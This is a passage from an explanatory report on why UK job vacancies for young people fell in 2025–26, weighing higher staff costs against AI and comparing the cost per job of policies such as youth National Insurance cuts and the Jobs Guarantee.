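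Small firms seem to be further evidence that staff costs contributed to the fall. Denton (2026) reported in *Job vacancies fall to their lowest rate in 12 years* that businesses with fewer than ten employees lost 22,000 vacancies in the latest figures, equal to the net fall across the whole economy. Small firms told the ONS that labour costs were a reason for not recruiting. They are also the firms least likely to report cutting jobs because of AI.

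Yet many of the smallest firms pay no more National Insurance than before. When the government raised the tax, it also raised the Employment Allowance, which eligible employers deduct from their bill, from £5,000 to £10,500. A shop with three staff like the full-time 24-year-old in the cost table now owes nothing, but would have owed about £800 a year under the old rules. For a firm like that, higher wages are more likely to be a problem than the tax.

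Staff costs are a poor explanation for the steep fall in adverts for software developers and consultants. The minimum wage doesn't affect these jobs, and the tax rise adds only about 2% to the cost of employing someone on £60,000. AI, home working and the end of the hiring boom are better explanations. In customer service and administration, where adverts have also fallen sharply, many jobs are both low-paid and highly exposed to AI, so either staff costs or AI could explain the fall.

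The IFS found that recent graduates haven't lost ground since 2022 compared with other young people leaving education, as they should have if AI were mainly removing graduate jobs. When 15% of recent graduates are not in education, employment or training, the rate for recent leavers without degrees is usually about 25%, and that relationship has held. This is evidence against a large AI effect confined to graduates, but not against one that affects both groups. AI could also have hurt graduates while minimum wages hurt those without degrees, leaving the gap unchanged.

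### Staff costs in the Morgan Stanley figure

The bank's first survey included supermarkets, where payroll costs rose more than in most industries. British employers knew about the tax rise for almost all of the twelve months the survey covered, and paid it for about half of that time. Some of the 8% net job loss they attributed to AI may therefore be a response to staff costs, particularly as Britain's result was poor mainly because its firms hired less.

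The second survey offers a rough check. Its twelve months fell almost entirely after the tax rise, but it covered better-paid industries, where the tax adds proportionally less to staff costs. The British loss was smaller, at 6%, as we would expect if staff costs had inflated the first figure, though the difference could be due to chance.

### When dearer staff make software worth buying

Higher staff costs can also lead a firm to automate. Suppose a system costs £50,000 and can do all the work of one full-time clerk on the adult minimum wage. The clerk would have cost £25,069 a year in pay and National Insurance before the tax rise, and now costs £25,852. The system therefore pays for itself about three weeks sooner, which would rarely change a firm's decision.

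The difference is much larger for a 19-year-old on the youth rate. The system would take three years to pay for itself with the youth rate at 72% of the adult rate, but only about two and a half years at 85%. A firm that wants its money back within two and a half years might now buy the system and stop hiring school leavers for that job.

In such a case both causes were necessary, and there is no correct way to split the lost job between them. But cheaper software can change the decision far more than the tax did. If the price of the system fell to £25,000, it would pay for itself in about a year under either set of tax rules. High interest rates discourage a large purchase, since a firm that borrows £50,000 at 6% pays £3,000 in interest in the first year. They have less effect on a monthly subscription to an AI tool.

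### Who blames what

The head of LinkedIn in Britain has said that AI is not the main cause of the fall, while hiring managers polled by the recruitment company Reed blamed AI. They may be thinking of different jobs. A manager who recruits office juniors sees the tasks that AI has taken over, but someone looking at the whole market also counts jobs in shops and cafés and on building sites.

The CBI said in January 2026 that "business cost pressures" were increasingly driving the cooling of the labour market. Its members pay the tax, so they gain if the government accepts that explanation. Huw Pill, the Bank of England's chief economist, who has no such interest, told a parliamentary committee that the tax rise and higher youth minimum wages "have had a particular effect on young people" aged 16 to 21, according to MoneyWeek's *The scourge of youth unemployment in Britain*. The minimum wage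 could have had that effect directly, but the tax could have done so mostly indirectly, for example if a restaurant with a larger tax bill for its older staff stopped recruiting teenagers.

Fletcher's view that the effect of AI is hard to separate from wider economic forces is the easiest to defend. Most of the other views rest on a single cause, but shop assistants and software developers are losing openings for different reasons.

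### What would help

The CBI wants the government to reverse the payroll tax rises. That would help many employers, but it is an expensive way to create jobs for young people, because most of the money goes to firms for staff they would employ anyway. Economists call this share *deadweight*. Cominetti and colleagues compared several policies by their cost per additional young person in work for a year.

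| Policy | Additional young people in work | Cost for each |
|---|---|---|
| Restore the 2024 tax threshold for under-25s | 7,000 | £137,000 |
| Abolish employers' National Insurance for under-25s | 38,000 | £132,000 |
| Youth Jobs Grant: £3,000 for hiring someone aged 18–24 after six months on benefits | 2,800 | £37,000 |
| Jobs Guarantee: six months' wages for someone aged 18–24 after 18 months on benefits | 17,500 | £38,000 |

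The targeted schemes cost less per job but reach fewer people. Their results are also uncertain, because an employer can use the Jobs Guarantee to fill an existing vacancy, and one young person may then replace another. Better rules could help. A German scheme made employers repay part of the subsidy if they dismissed the worker too soon, and its deadweight was 20% to 30%, compared with an estimated 86% for the Youth Jobs Grant.

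Holding down youth minimum wages would cost the Treasury nothing, but up to 230,000 young workers would have earned less in 2025–26. Someone aged 18 to 20 working 25 hours a week would have lost about £130 a month, or £1,600 a year. Cominetti and colleagues recommend pausing the increases and reconsidering whether the youth and adult rates should ever be equal.

The government's 2026 AI training schemes make the most sense if firms can't find enough people who know how to use AI. If a shop can't afford another assistant, or software already does the junior work, training may help one applicant beat another without adding a job. Westminster Brief's *Unemployed Young People* (2026) reports that the work and pensions secretary, Pat McFadden, told Parliament in June that the government was putting an additional £2.5 billion over three years into its youth guarantee and the growth and skills levy,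 which funds apprenticeships.

Two weeks before the October 2026 Budget, *Healey looks to lower business costs of hiring Neets* (Alencar, 2026) reported that a measure to make NEETs cheaper to hire looked likely. The chancellor, John Healey, presented the Budget on 28 October as "breathing space" for families and businesses facing rising costs (HM Treasury, *Budget 2026*, 2026). From April 2027, young people will be able to join the Jobs Guarantee after 12 months on benefits instead of 18 (EconoTimes, *UK Estimates 981,000 Young People Outside Work, Education and Training*, 2026), a change Cominetti and colleagues had recommended in June.

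Three weeks after the Budget, a government-commissioned review led by the former minister Alan Milburn published its final recommendations, including a local service combining careers, health and employment support, and a guarantee of education, training or work. The review aims to cut the NEET rate to 5%, but estimates that its reforms, even if fully implemented, would probably cut the rate only to about 6.8% by 2036. Vigar reported that many employers, particularly small ones, were still cautious about hiring.
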